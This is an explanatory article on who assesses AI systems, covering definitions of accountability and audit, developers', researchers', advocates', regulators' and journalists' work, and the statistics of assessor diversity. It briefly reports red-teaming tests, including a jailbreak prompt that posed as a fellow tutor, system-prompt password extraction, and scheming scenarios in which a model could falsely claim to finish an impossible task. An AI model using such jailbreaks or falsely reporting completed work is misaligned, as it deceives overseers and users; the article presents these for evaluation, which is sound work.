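# Who assesses AI systems: developers, researchers, advocates, policymakers and journalists in AI accountability

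## What it means to hold an AI system to account

AI accountability is the practice of making the people who build and run artificial intelligence systems answer for what those systems do. It relies on assessors, the people or organizations that examine a system and judge it against a stated expectation, such as a law or an advertised error rate. The company that built the system is normally the first to assess it. University researchers, campaign groups, public bodies and reporters also assess systems, sometimes against the company's wishes. Regulators have banned practices and companies have withdrawn features after these outsiders produced the evidence.

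### Why faults show up in use

Most of the systems in question use machine learning. In ordinary software, a programmer writes out the steps, and someone who can read the program can work out why it gave a particular answer. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a procedure for learning from them. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, uses the common example of a program that learns to recognize cats. Programmers feed it pictures and tell it which ones show cats, and after enough of them it can sort new pictures. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the answers come out right. These numbers contain no written rule for identifying a cat, so the programmers can read every one of them and still not know exactly how the program reaches its results.

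Developers find faults mainly by testing the system, and they can run only the tests that somebody thinks of. Danaé Metaxa's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania tested chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, on the kinds of questions people ask about abortion law. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) reports that the answers were right about 78% of the time across the fifty states, but 99% of the time in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota. The average alone would not have shown that accuracy was lower where the law was more restrictive, which is also where a wrong answer can do more damage.

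Developers do find some faults before release. Amazon made headlines in 2018 for dropping a hiring algorithm after its own reviewers found that it discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) treats the case as a rare public glimpse of a company's internal checks. But findings from before release become outdated as developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it and users find new uses for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

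### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word to mean little more than good behaviour, and Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough to determine whether an institution was accountable. He had the institutions of the European Union in mind, but the test works just as well on a company.

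Holding a company to account for an AI system means that a person or body, known as a forum, can question the company and require it to justify its conduct. Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition. A company that publishes a long technical report on its model, addressed to nobody in particular, is being transparent, which helps a forum do its work, but nobody has yet questioned the company. A company that asks campaigners for their views before a launch is consulting them, but it does not have to justify its decisions to them afterwards.

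The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. Scholars disagreed about whether they belong in the definition, and some thought that explaining and debating were enough. Bovens included them because the possibility of a sanction, even if none is imposed, separates an actor who must answer from one who chooses to share information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes the same position on AI and adds a further step, updating the system, because the purpose of judging past conduct is to improve later conduct.

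In practice, the actor held to account for an AI system's conduct has to be a company or a public agency, since a model cannot pay a fine. Deciding which company is harder, because one firm may train a model, a second build a recruitment product on it, and a third use the product to turn applicants away. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed people working on AI audits, and 86% said that the vendor and the client are both responsible for bias in purchased tools or data. There is also a problem of many eyes, because the same company may have to answer to a regulator, a court, a legislature, its customers and the public, and each will judge it by different criteria.

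Johnson thinks the definition needs an amendment before it fits AI. Bovens describes settled arrangements, in which both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. If residents ask a factory what chemicals it is releasing into their water, and the factory replies that no law obliges it to tell them, there is no accountability on a strict reading of the definition. Johnson objects that obligations come into being through such demands, and that accountability for algorithms is at this stage. That seems right as an account of how obligations start, although the residents still don't have the information they asked for.

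### Evidence without power

Finding a fault in a system is different from imposing a consequence for it, as the airline booking system SABRE shows. American Airlines developed SABRE in 1960 for travel agents to book seats. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from its search results and that passengers ended up rebooked on American's planes. They compiled data on the pattern, in what Penn Engineering counts among the earliest known audits of this kind. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US regulator, opened an investigation in 1983. American's president replied, in effect, that of course the system favoured American, because that was why the company had built it. The Board eventually banned what it termed "display bias".

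The rivals had the evidence, but the Board had the authority over American's screens. Even a frank admission from the top of the company did not settle the matter until the Board acted. Bovens saw the same division in government, where audit offices can expose waste but usually depend on parliament to stop it. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) concludes more generally that audits produce information, which forums must then work to understand and apply.

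Holding an AI system to account can take years. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers target ads in discriminatory ways. The company settled with the Justice Department only in 2022, as Guillaud (2026) recounts in *Auditer l'IA*.

### What counts as an audit

Guillaud reviewed *Auditing AI*, a short book that MIT Press published in 2026. Its eleven authors, who write as the Marquand House Collective, include computer scientists, a historian, a sociologist and a journalist. One of them, Matias (2026), describes it in *Book: Auditing AI* as a quick introduction for managers, lawyers, officials and reporters who need to know whether software is doing what they expect. The book defines an AI audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" attached to an AI system.

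That wording leaves open who does the evaluating and why. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as having an identified target, a stated expectation, an assessor separate from the team that engineered the system, and accountability as its aim. A company's own staff can carry out an audit if they are distinct enough from the people who built the system, but a laboratory study of fairness that examines no particular product or model does not qualify. This definition is close to the older industrial one. The ISO 9000 standard on quality management, as reproduced in the *Audit* entry of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process, and treats people as independent if they bear no responsibility for the activity under review.

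An audit is an assessment of a named system by people separate from the team that built it, done so that someone has to answer for the result. "Assessment" is a broader term that also covers a developer's routine tests and an academic's comparison of ten models.

Researchers disagree about the access an AI audit should involve. Metaxa, who also co-wrote the book, tells Penn Engineering that AI audits work from the outside, without a view of the system's internals and typically without the company's cooperation. This describes what most auditors can do now, though Metaxa hopes that regulators will one day compel companies to provide data. A financial auditor, by contrast, can already require a client to hand over its financial records. Brundage and colleagues think the riskiest AI systems need audits much closer to financial ones, and they reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for work on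 the most capable systems that relies on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

Access alone would not be enough, because there has to be something to inspect. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) borrows the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea that auditing partly involves making things auditable, by agreeing on what counts as acceptable evidence and preparing organisations to supply it. Laws do not always help, because a provision that mentions an "audit" could mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous independent review, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

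### First, second and third parties

Auditors in many industries classify themselves by "party". Costanza-Chock and colleagues call an audit first-party if the company's own team does it, second-party if a contractor does it, and third-party if the auditor has no contract with the company. Standards organizations use the same labels differently. For ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, the second party is typically a customer inspecting a supplier, and the third party is a certification body or a regulator. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for auditors who work under agreements with the developer and are often paid by it.

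This can mislead buyers. The recruitment-software company pymetrics paid for an audit by academic contractors, who examined its code and ran it on deliberately biased data. Several pymetrics employees co-wrote the resulting paper. The company marketed the work as a "third-party audit", and many researchers in the field signed an open letter objecting.

A plainer way to divide assessors is by employment and contract. Outside assessors are those the developer does not employ. Those who work under a contract with the developer or operator of the system are hired assessors, and those without one are external assessors. Birhane and colleagues also divide assessors by whether they have a contract, but call everyone who has one "internal", so a hired accounting firm counts as an internal auditor. They apply the word even to the "independent auditors" whom large online platforms must engage under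 the European Union's Digital Services Act.

| Who examines the system | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | ANSI | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party | Internal |
| A hired assessor | Second party | First party if the work is for the developer's own purposes; third party if it leads to certification | Internal |
| An external assessor, such as a reporter | Third party | No obvious place | External |

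### The four stages

Birhane and colleagues break an audit into four stages, though not every audit goes through all of them.

To discover harms, the assessor picks a system, works out who might suffer from it, and decides what kind of damage to look for. Leads may come from the people affected or from the assessor's own investigation. Later measurement will rarely reveal what the assessor overlooks at this stage. In the 2022 survey, age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected categories that more than half of auditors said they considered.

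**Setting the standard.** The assessor states what the system ought to do. The standard can be as loose as a published ethical principle or as precise as the four-fifths rule that American employers use. Under that rule, if a hiring tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so the tool's results need explaining. In the abortion study, the standard was the law, which Metaxa's team had to compile state by state, with gestational limits and exceptions. The choice of standard can determine whether a system passes. Reid Blackman, who runs an AI ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that "you can't be fair according to all metrics at the same time", so somebody has to make an ethical decision about which metric fits the case.

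**Measuring performance.** The assessor gathers evidence of what the system does and compares it with the standard. Metaxa's team collected thousands of chatbot answers and checked them against the law. How much an assessor can measure depends heavily on what the developer lets it see.

**Communicating the result.** The findings go to whoever might act on them, such as the company's engineers or lawyers, a regulator, or the public. Kun describes a later scheme with seven stages, which splits information gathering into two stages and ends with "audit advocacy". He matches that last stage to the sanction in Bovens's account. This stretches the word "sanction", because an assessor who campaigns on a finding is trying to get a forum to impose one, and the forum may decline.

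### Who the assessors are, and how many

Five groups do most of this work. Developers test their own systems and sometimes hire others to do so. Researchers, mostly at universities and non-profit institutes, study systems and publish what they find. Advocates, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, investigate on behalf of the people they represent. Policymakers, including legislators, regulators and standards bodies, set expectations and sometimes examine systems themselves. Journalists investigate for their readers, and newsrooms such as ProPublica and the Markup have built teams to do this. The groups and their roles overlap. For example, a regulator is an assessor when it tests a product and a forum when it rules on the results.

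Nobody has a current count of the people who assess AI systems. The best early attempt is the field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which listed 438 individuals at 189 organisations. It is now out of date, since it appeared in 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT, and it included anyone whose work bore directly on audits, not only auditors. Of the 152 people who answered the accompanying survey, 56 had taken part in an audit. Ninety respondents were in the United States, and the survey found one auditor each in Africa, Asia and South America. Some of that imbalance arose because the researchers worked in English and from the United States. Birhane and colleagues separately found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in the computing venues they searched.

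Only 7% of the auditors in the survey used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, four supplied results. Twenty-eight of 43 said the audited company had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. Four in five had recommended changes that the system's owners never made.

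## What developers, researchers, advocates, policymakers and journalists each do

The groups that assess AI systems have different goals, which affect what they examine and how. In a 2024 review, Birhane and colleagues compared audits across academia and six other settings: journalism, civil society, government, companies' published audit reports, law firms and consulting agencies. They wanted to learn which audits lead to a change in the system or in the rules around it.

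### Comparing the groups

For the academic part, they went through the proceedings of several smaller computing conferences by hand and searched two large libraries of computing papers for words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness", which produced the 341 studies. They did not search general science journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, or economics or sociology journals.

Outside academia, they chose a few organizations in each setting and read their reports and websites. The sample had two newsrooms (ProPublica and the Markup), six civil society groups, two government bodies, three law firms and three consultancies.

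Law firms and consultancies mostly serve whoever hires them. Luminos.Law checks legal compliance for companies and markets much of its work as confidential. Foxglove, a British non-profit, brings cases for content moderators and warehouse workers. The table below therefore groups the firms that companies hire with the developers, and Foxglove with the advocates. It otherwise follows the comparison by Birhane and colleagues.

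| Group | Usual motive | Usual target | Usual method | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and the firms they hire | Comply with the law, find ethical problems, limit damage to the company | Their own products and internal tools | Internal tests, document review, consulting experts | Changes to company practice, with few details published |
| Researchers | Publish, set standards for the field | Online platforms, models, datasets, public-service algorithms | Statistical tests, simulations, interviews | Often unclear; press coverage and the occasional fix |
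| Advocates | Protect the people they represent, change policy | Surveillance technology, government decision systems, platforms | Records requests, forensic analysis of devices, interviews | Lawsuits won, moratoriums, systems withdrawn |
| Policymakers | Enforce rules, set standards | Data practices of companies and public agencies | Document review, interviews, testing | Fines and standards |
| Journalists | Hold powerful organizations to account in public | Large technology companies, public-service algorithms | Automated data collection, data donated by readers, interviews | Regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to the system |

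Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to accountability, and that academic audits tend to have less visible effects than other audits. Among academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned "bias" in some form, but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Counting words is a rough measure, since a study can help hold a company to account without using the term, but their reading of the papers also showed that most academic audits measured a problem without asking anyone for a specific change.

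They rated journalism the most effective setting. That ranking needs some caution because they compared every academic audit they could find with the work of two newsrooms chosen for their prominence. A local paper whose investigation of an algorithm had no effect would not be in the sample. They also attribute an audit's effectiveness less to who does it than to its goal, target and scope. A company finds it harder to ignore an audit that names its product and demands a particular change.

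### Developers

Companies rarely publish the detailed results of their internal tests. OpenAI and Anthropic made an exception in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests.

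OpenAI's tests covered four kinds of behaviour.

- **Following the right instructions.** The testers hid a password in the instructions that a business would give the model, then posed as users trying to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores on this test.
- **Resisting jailbreaks**, which are attempts to talk a model out of its trained-in limits. The Claude models did less well here than o3 and o4-mini. In one test the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and withhold the answer. The most successful prompt, which beat all but one model, calmly claimed to come from a fellow tutor who was evaluating the lesson.
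- **Avoiding made-up facts.** The Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more things up. None of the models could browse the web, and OpenAI noted that with browsing they all do extremely well on such questions.
- **Scheming**, meaning deceptive conduct in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had built 13 staged scenarios, including one with an impossible programming task that the model could falsely claim to have finished. OpenAI o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least.

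The scores partly reflect how OpenAI marked the answers. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In one example, a landlord asked Opus 4 for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Its answer was scored as a failure, although it told him to apply lawful criteria to everyone and listed his duties under the Fair Housing Act.

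Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that these two models and o4-mini more often helped with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

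OpenAI accepted that its models could improve in several areas, which it said generally matched its existing research priorities. It also said that GPT-5, which it had launched a few weeks before publishing, was substantially better on misuse and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The exercise did not include GPT-5, so the reader has only OpenAI's word for that improvement. Both companies acted voluntarily, so Anthropic could publish its criticism but could not make OpenAI fix anything.

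The exercise does seem a real improvement on a company evaluating its own models. It also shows that developers tend to miss weaknesses their own models don't have. Human testers had found many of the prompts by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI had developed most of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Such tests check Claude for the known weaknesses of OpenAI's models and could miss a weakness peculiar to Claude.

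Having a rival test a company's models helps only up to a point, because OpenAI and Anthropic worry about similar things. OpenAI observed that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research agenda, though a few, such as one on whistleblowing, were less familiar. The scenarios and scores don't measure how often ordinary users run into these problems, and OpenAI said it was not trying to estimate that.

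### Researchers

University researchers can spend months repeating the same measurement, which few other assessors have a reason to do. Sarah Cen, now at Carnegie Mellon University, and her colleagues did this for the 2024 American presidential election in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They asked a dozen language models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November and collected about 16 million responses.

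The team repeatedly asked the models which candidates they associated with various adjectives, and Fortune (2025) reported that the answers changed after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate. Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris's scores rose for some of the adjectives on which he lost ground, including "charismatic" and "compassionate", while Donald Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers warned that the change of candidate did not necessarily cause these shifts. They also found that the models were sensitive to steering, which means adding words to a prompt that nudge the answer one way.

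The paper appeared in September 2025, ten months after the election, so voters could not have used its findings. OpenAI had also launched a new flagship model in the meantime. Academic work can be faster. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 to study AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with search results, and released a paper in May. They chose this product because it reaches more than two billion people, who may not realize that AI wrote what they are reading.

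Like other research projects, both ended. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for running such measurements permanently so that policymakers and the public can follow how AI affects politics.

A persistent weakness of academic audits is their distance from the people a system affects. Birhane and colleagues found that studies of products and models seldom involve those people, and that many prominent ones had co-authors at large technology companies, who were usually examining their own employers' systems. The exceptions are what they call ecosystem audits, which look at the people and institutions around a system as well as its outputs. For one such audit, researchers ran workshops with families and front-line staff affected by child-welfare algorithms. But only 15 of the abstracts Birhane and colleagues analysed described an ecosystem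 audit, and six of those mentioned interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods.

Academic audits have changed products. The best-known case is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Companies improved their systems after the study came out.

### Advocates

Advocates focus on the people they want to protect, and they often go to court. Idaho used an algorithm to calculate cuts in support for people with developmental disabilities, and the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an injunction against the cuts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, won a student's lawsuit against the exam-surveillance company Proctorio. Birhane and colleagues cite both cases as examples of how civil society groups get results.

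A study before the American midterm elections of November 2026 is an example of assessment without a lawsuit. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that describes its work as research and development for democracy, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to study the answers voters were getting from seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers copied their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that they would resemble what people really ask. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races.

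Innovating for the Public Good published *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) on 26 October, about a week before the vote. In that month's sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The non-profit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave inaccurate or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

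Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR's November 2026 article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Other companies' software sends questions to the model through this interface, and the consumer app can add protections that such software lacks. In 2024, for instance, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that Anthropic was trying out a pop-up in Claude that sent people with election questions to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting website.

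The objection is fair in principle, because a test meant to show what voters see should use the product that voters use. But the non-profit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards do not explain the errors, though a link to an official source might still help someone who has just read a wrong answer. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, said instead that it had improved the product's election answers.

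The interface matters less when the question is about the model itself. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI also accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public developer interface. This misled nobody, because both companies had agreed to loosen some safeguards and disclosed this.

A separate test gives the non-profit's findings some support. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, says it collected 2,400 answers from six chatbots, with many of the questions tailored to ten states. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 6% of the answers to ordinary English questions were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. The combined 12% is close to the non-profit's 13.9%, although the questions and some of the products were different.

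ISD also found that OpenAI's model did much better than Anthropic's, with 89% of its answers complete and accurate compared with 64% of Anthropic's. ISD's headline figure of 29% faulty answers looks much worse than the non-profit's, mainly because ISD also counted incomplete and unclear answers as faulty.

Both tests found that Spanish speakers got worse service. In ISD's sample, 55% of Spanish answers were inaccurate or incomplete. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of its Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The group's founder, Page Gardner, proposed that AI systems should not provide simple facts they cannot get right. A chatbot that followed her advice would refuse more often, but her organization treats refusals as a failing when the question is in Spanish.

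Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes how people used Claude during the election, based on the company's own data. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting. Most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register, rather than advice on whom to vote for. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources. The advocates measured whether answers were right, but had to guess what people ask. Anthropic's figures are useful because the company can see what people ask, but counting conversations doesn't measure whether the answers about registration were correct.

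Advocates tend to look only for problems that matter to their cause. The non-profit tested how chatbots handle popular lines of attack on Democratic candidates in ten races, and its release describes no matching test for Republicans. The results may well be accurate, but they cannot show whether the chatbots treat the two parties alike. Another weakness, according to Birhane and colleagues, is that civil society groups are practised at publicity and campaigning but sometimes lack the skills for complicated statistical work.

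### Policymakers

Some public bodies have the legal authority to demand evidence, which the other groups lack. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, can audit organizations that request it and others that it chooses itself. Its auditors read documents, run tests and interview key staff. They give one of four grades, from "high" assurance to "very limited", and recommend improvements. The ICO can also fine those who break the law, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software and publishes guidance on managing AI risks, but it cannot make anyone follow the guidance.

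Some public bodies examine the government's own use of algorithms. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine systems, including one the police used to forecast where crimes would occur. It applied its own framework, which covers areas such as who is responsible for an algorithm, the quality of its data, privacy and computer security. Three of the nine systems met all the basic requirements.

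Two years later, the Court broadened its review in *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024) and counted 433 AI systems across Dutch central government. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. The count cannot show whether the six algorithms from 2022 improved, but it suggests that checking AI systems for risks was still not widespread.

Official audits are more likely to check procedures than results. Birhane and colleagues describe regulators' audits as procedural rather than substantive, meaning that they check whether an organization has followed applicable rules and standards. These checks are useful, and missing paperwork can be a sign of deeper problems. But an agency could document its data, name a responsible manager and secure its servers, and still run a model that treats some people unfairly. An auditor would have to test the model's decisions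 to detect this.

### Journalists

Reporters often begin with a tip, and many of the organizations they investigate don't want to be examined. ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, became the model for a lot of later work on algorithms. To investigate discriminatory advertising, The Markup recorded what Facebook showed to volunteers. Its reporters also studied how Amazon ranks products by training a model to predict where a product would appear.

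The Washington Post examined chatbots in the same election season as the advocates. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, gave six of the most popular chatbots addresses in every county in the United States and asked for a list of the races and candidates there. They analysed more than 3,000 of these guides. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases the chatbots did not give the address's congressional district.

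Schaul and Duncan also traced where the errors came from. Chatbots often relied on inaccurate websites, some of which appeared to be written with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had advertised partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but the chatbots still made serious mistakes. Tracing errors to their sources is more useful to a developer than an error rate, because it shows which part of the product needs fixing.

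With enough persistence, reporters can sometimes obtain the system itself. Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, obtained the model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations, along with the data behind it. It published the results with *WIRED* in *Suspicion Machines* (2023). The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations, and it scored people on 315 characteristics. The reporters could change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each move a person up the list.

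Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, so the investigation explained a harm that was over. Other governments had refused to hand over similar systems. Rotterdam cooperated and received the closest scrutiny and the worst publicity, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants openness.

Journalism that depends on tips will mostly find harms that somebody has noticed. A job applicant who doesn't know that a program ranked them last has no reason to call a newspaper, and a fault that harms millions of people slightly may never be reported. The Post avoided this problem by testing every county instead of waiting for complaints, but it had to know beforehand that voter guides were worth testing.

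## Why different kinds of assessors find different faults

An extra assessor is useful only if they can find something the others would miss. Ten people with the same training and habits may find a common fault almost every time and still have no chance of finding an unusual one.

### The chance that everyone misses a fault

Suppose assessor i has a probability pᵢⱼ of finding fault j, so the chance of missing it is 1 − pᵢⱼ. If n assessors work independently, meaning that one's success or failure has no bearing on another's, the chance that they all miss it is the product:

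(1 − p₁ⱼ) × (1 − p₂ⱼ) × … × (1 − pₙⱼ)

If ten similar assessors each have a 0.3 chance of finding an ordinary fault, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 0.03, so the group finds it 97% of the time. The same ten may have no chance of finding another fault, for example because it appears only in a language none of them reads, and adding a thousand more people like them would not help. Replacing one of the ten with someone who reads the language and has a 0.2 chance of noticing the fault raises the group's chance of finding it from zero to 20%. Even if the newcomer has no chance of finding the ordinary fault, the group's chance of finding that one falls only from 97% to 96%.

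An assessor can have no chance of finding a fault that its tests don't measure. NIST, the American standards agency, regularly tested commercial face recognition software for years without measuring whether the errors fell more heavily on some demographic groups. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, count this among the failures of official auditing, and note that it lasted until outsiders had published *Gender Shades*. The software turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men, a disparity that running the old test more often would not have revealed.

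Assessors may similarly overlook caste. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalized Indian communities. They argue that standard fairness tests check for the injustices that dominate American debate, mainly those involving race and gender. They found that only one of the 138 papers at the field's leading conference in 2019 and 2020 dealt substantially with a non-Western setting. Someone who learned from those papers how to test a lending model could test it carefully and never think to check for caste bias.

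The 97% figure also depends on the assessors working independently, and they often don't. Suppose all ten follow the same instruction sheet, and there is an even chance that the sheet directs them towards the fault. Each assessor has a 0.6 chance of finding the fault if it does, and no chance if it doesn't. Each assessor's overall chance is still 0.3, but the group now finds the fault only 50% of the time.

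The instructions given to assessors affect their results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system behave badly to find its faults. They then took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions and had the same AI attacker follow each one, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included definitions of harm. The attackers were AI models, so the size of the effect on human testers is uncertain, but humans must have the same basic problem of mostly looking where their instructions direct them.

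Red teams are probably more alike than they need to be. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. The 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) rarely drew on users' views when they assessed harms, though some tried to put themselves in a user's place. If such a team finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the system is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that in red-teaming generally, failing to find risks does not imply that the risks are low.

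### Estimating what nobody has found

Two assessors can compare their lists of faults to estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first assessor finds 40 faults, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second assessor found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the second assessor also found 30% of all the faults, then its 30 faults imply a total of about 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, so about 42 remain.

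The estimate relies on the second assessor being as likely to find a fault the first one missed as a fault the first one found. This is usually untrue, because some faults are easier for everybody to find. Suppose there are 100 faults, half of them easy and half hard, and two assessors each find 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 35 faults and they have 18.5 in common, so the formula gives a total of 66, which leaves out about a third of the faults.

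Specialization causes the opposite error. Suppose each assessor finds 60% of the faults in their own half of the system and 10% in the other's half. Each again finds 35 faults, but the overlap is now only 6, so the formula estimates a total of 204. The specialists found 64 different faults between them, compared with about 52 for the similar pair, but their estimate makes the system look far worse. Faults that neither assessor could find don't affect the overlap, so the formula cannot count them.

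Researchers still find the method useful where complete records don't exist. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out conditions for using it to estimate how many AI agent actions are missing from logs. In AI audits, the method may be most useful as a warning that two teams reporting nearly identical faults may have found almost everything, or may have looked in the same places.

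### Lessons from software bug bounties

Software security has much more data on this than AI does. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for each valid security flaw they report. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) uses more than 31,000 reports of flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, to compare what the companies' own security teams reported with what outsiders reported.

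Insiders and outsiders reported significantly different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that could read or write outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that tried to use memory it had already released. About 79% of outsiders' reports concerned the stable versions that the public uses, compared with 50% of insiders' reports.

Only 4% to 12% of flaws, depending on the browser and the version, had a second independent discoverer. Part of the reason is that a company that fixes a flaw quickly leaves nobody else time to find it, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a huge number of flaws remain undiscovered. Second discoveries tended to come within days of the first. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time.

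But outsiders are an imperfect substitute for attackers. They reported relatively few flaws in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often, although this comparison is based on just 18 exploited flaws.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many companies. The number of flaws found rose roughly as the number of researchers to the power of 1.1, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Each researcher soon ran short of flaws to find in any one programme. Later finds paid better, but not by enough to make up for the falling odds, so researchers had good reason to move to newer programmes. Finds per week declined with a programme's age t as about 1/t^0.4, so at ten times the age the rate was about 40% of its earlier level.

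Maillart and colleagues conclude that bug hunters are "complements", each with a mix of skills that others lack, and that companies should keep recruiting new ones instead of holding on to a few stars. The coverage formula gives this some support. If all the researchers were alike, returns would fall off quickly. In the earlier example, the tenth assessor adds only about one percentage point to the group's chance of finding the ordinary fault. The HackerOne figures show no such levelling off, but they compare different companies, and a company with a lot of code probably has more flaws and also attracts more researchers. That alone could produce much of the pattern.

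### Do people from different backgrounds judge AI differently?

A security flaw is fairly objective, since an attack either works or it doesn't. Whether a chatbot's answer is insulting is more a matter of judgement, which an assessor's background could affect.

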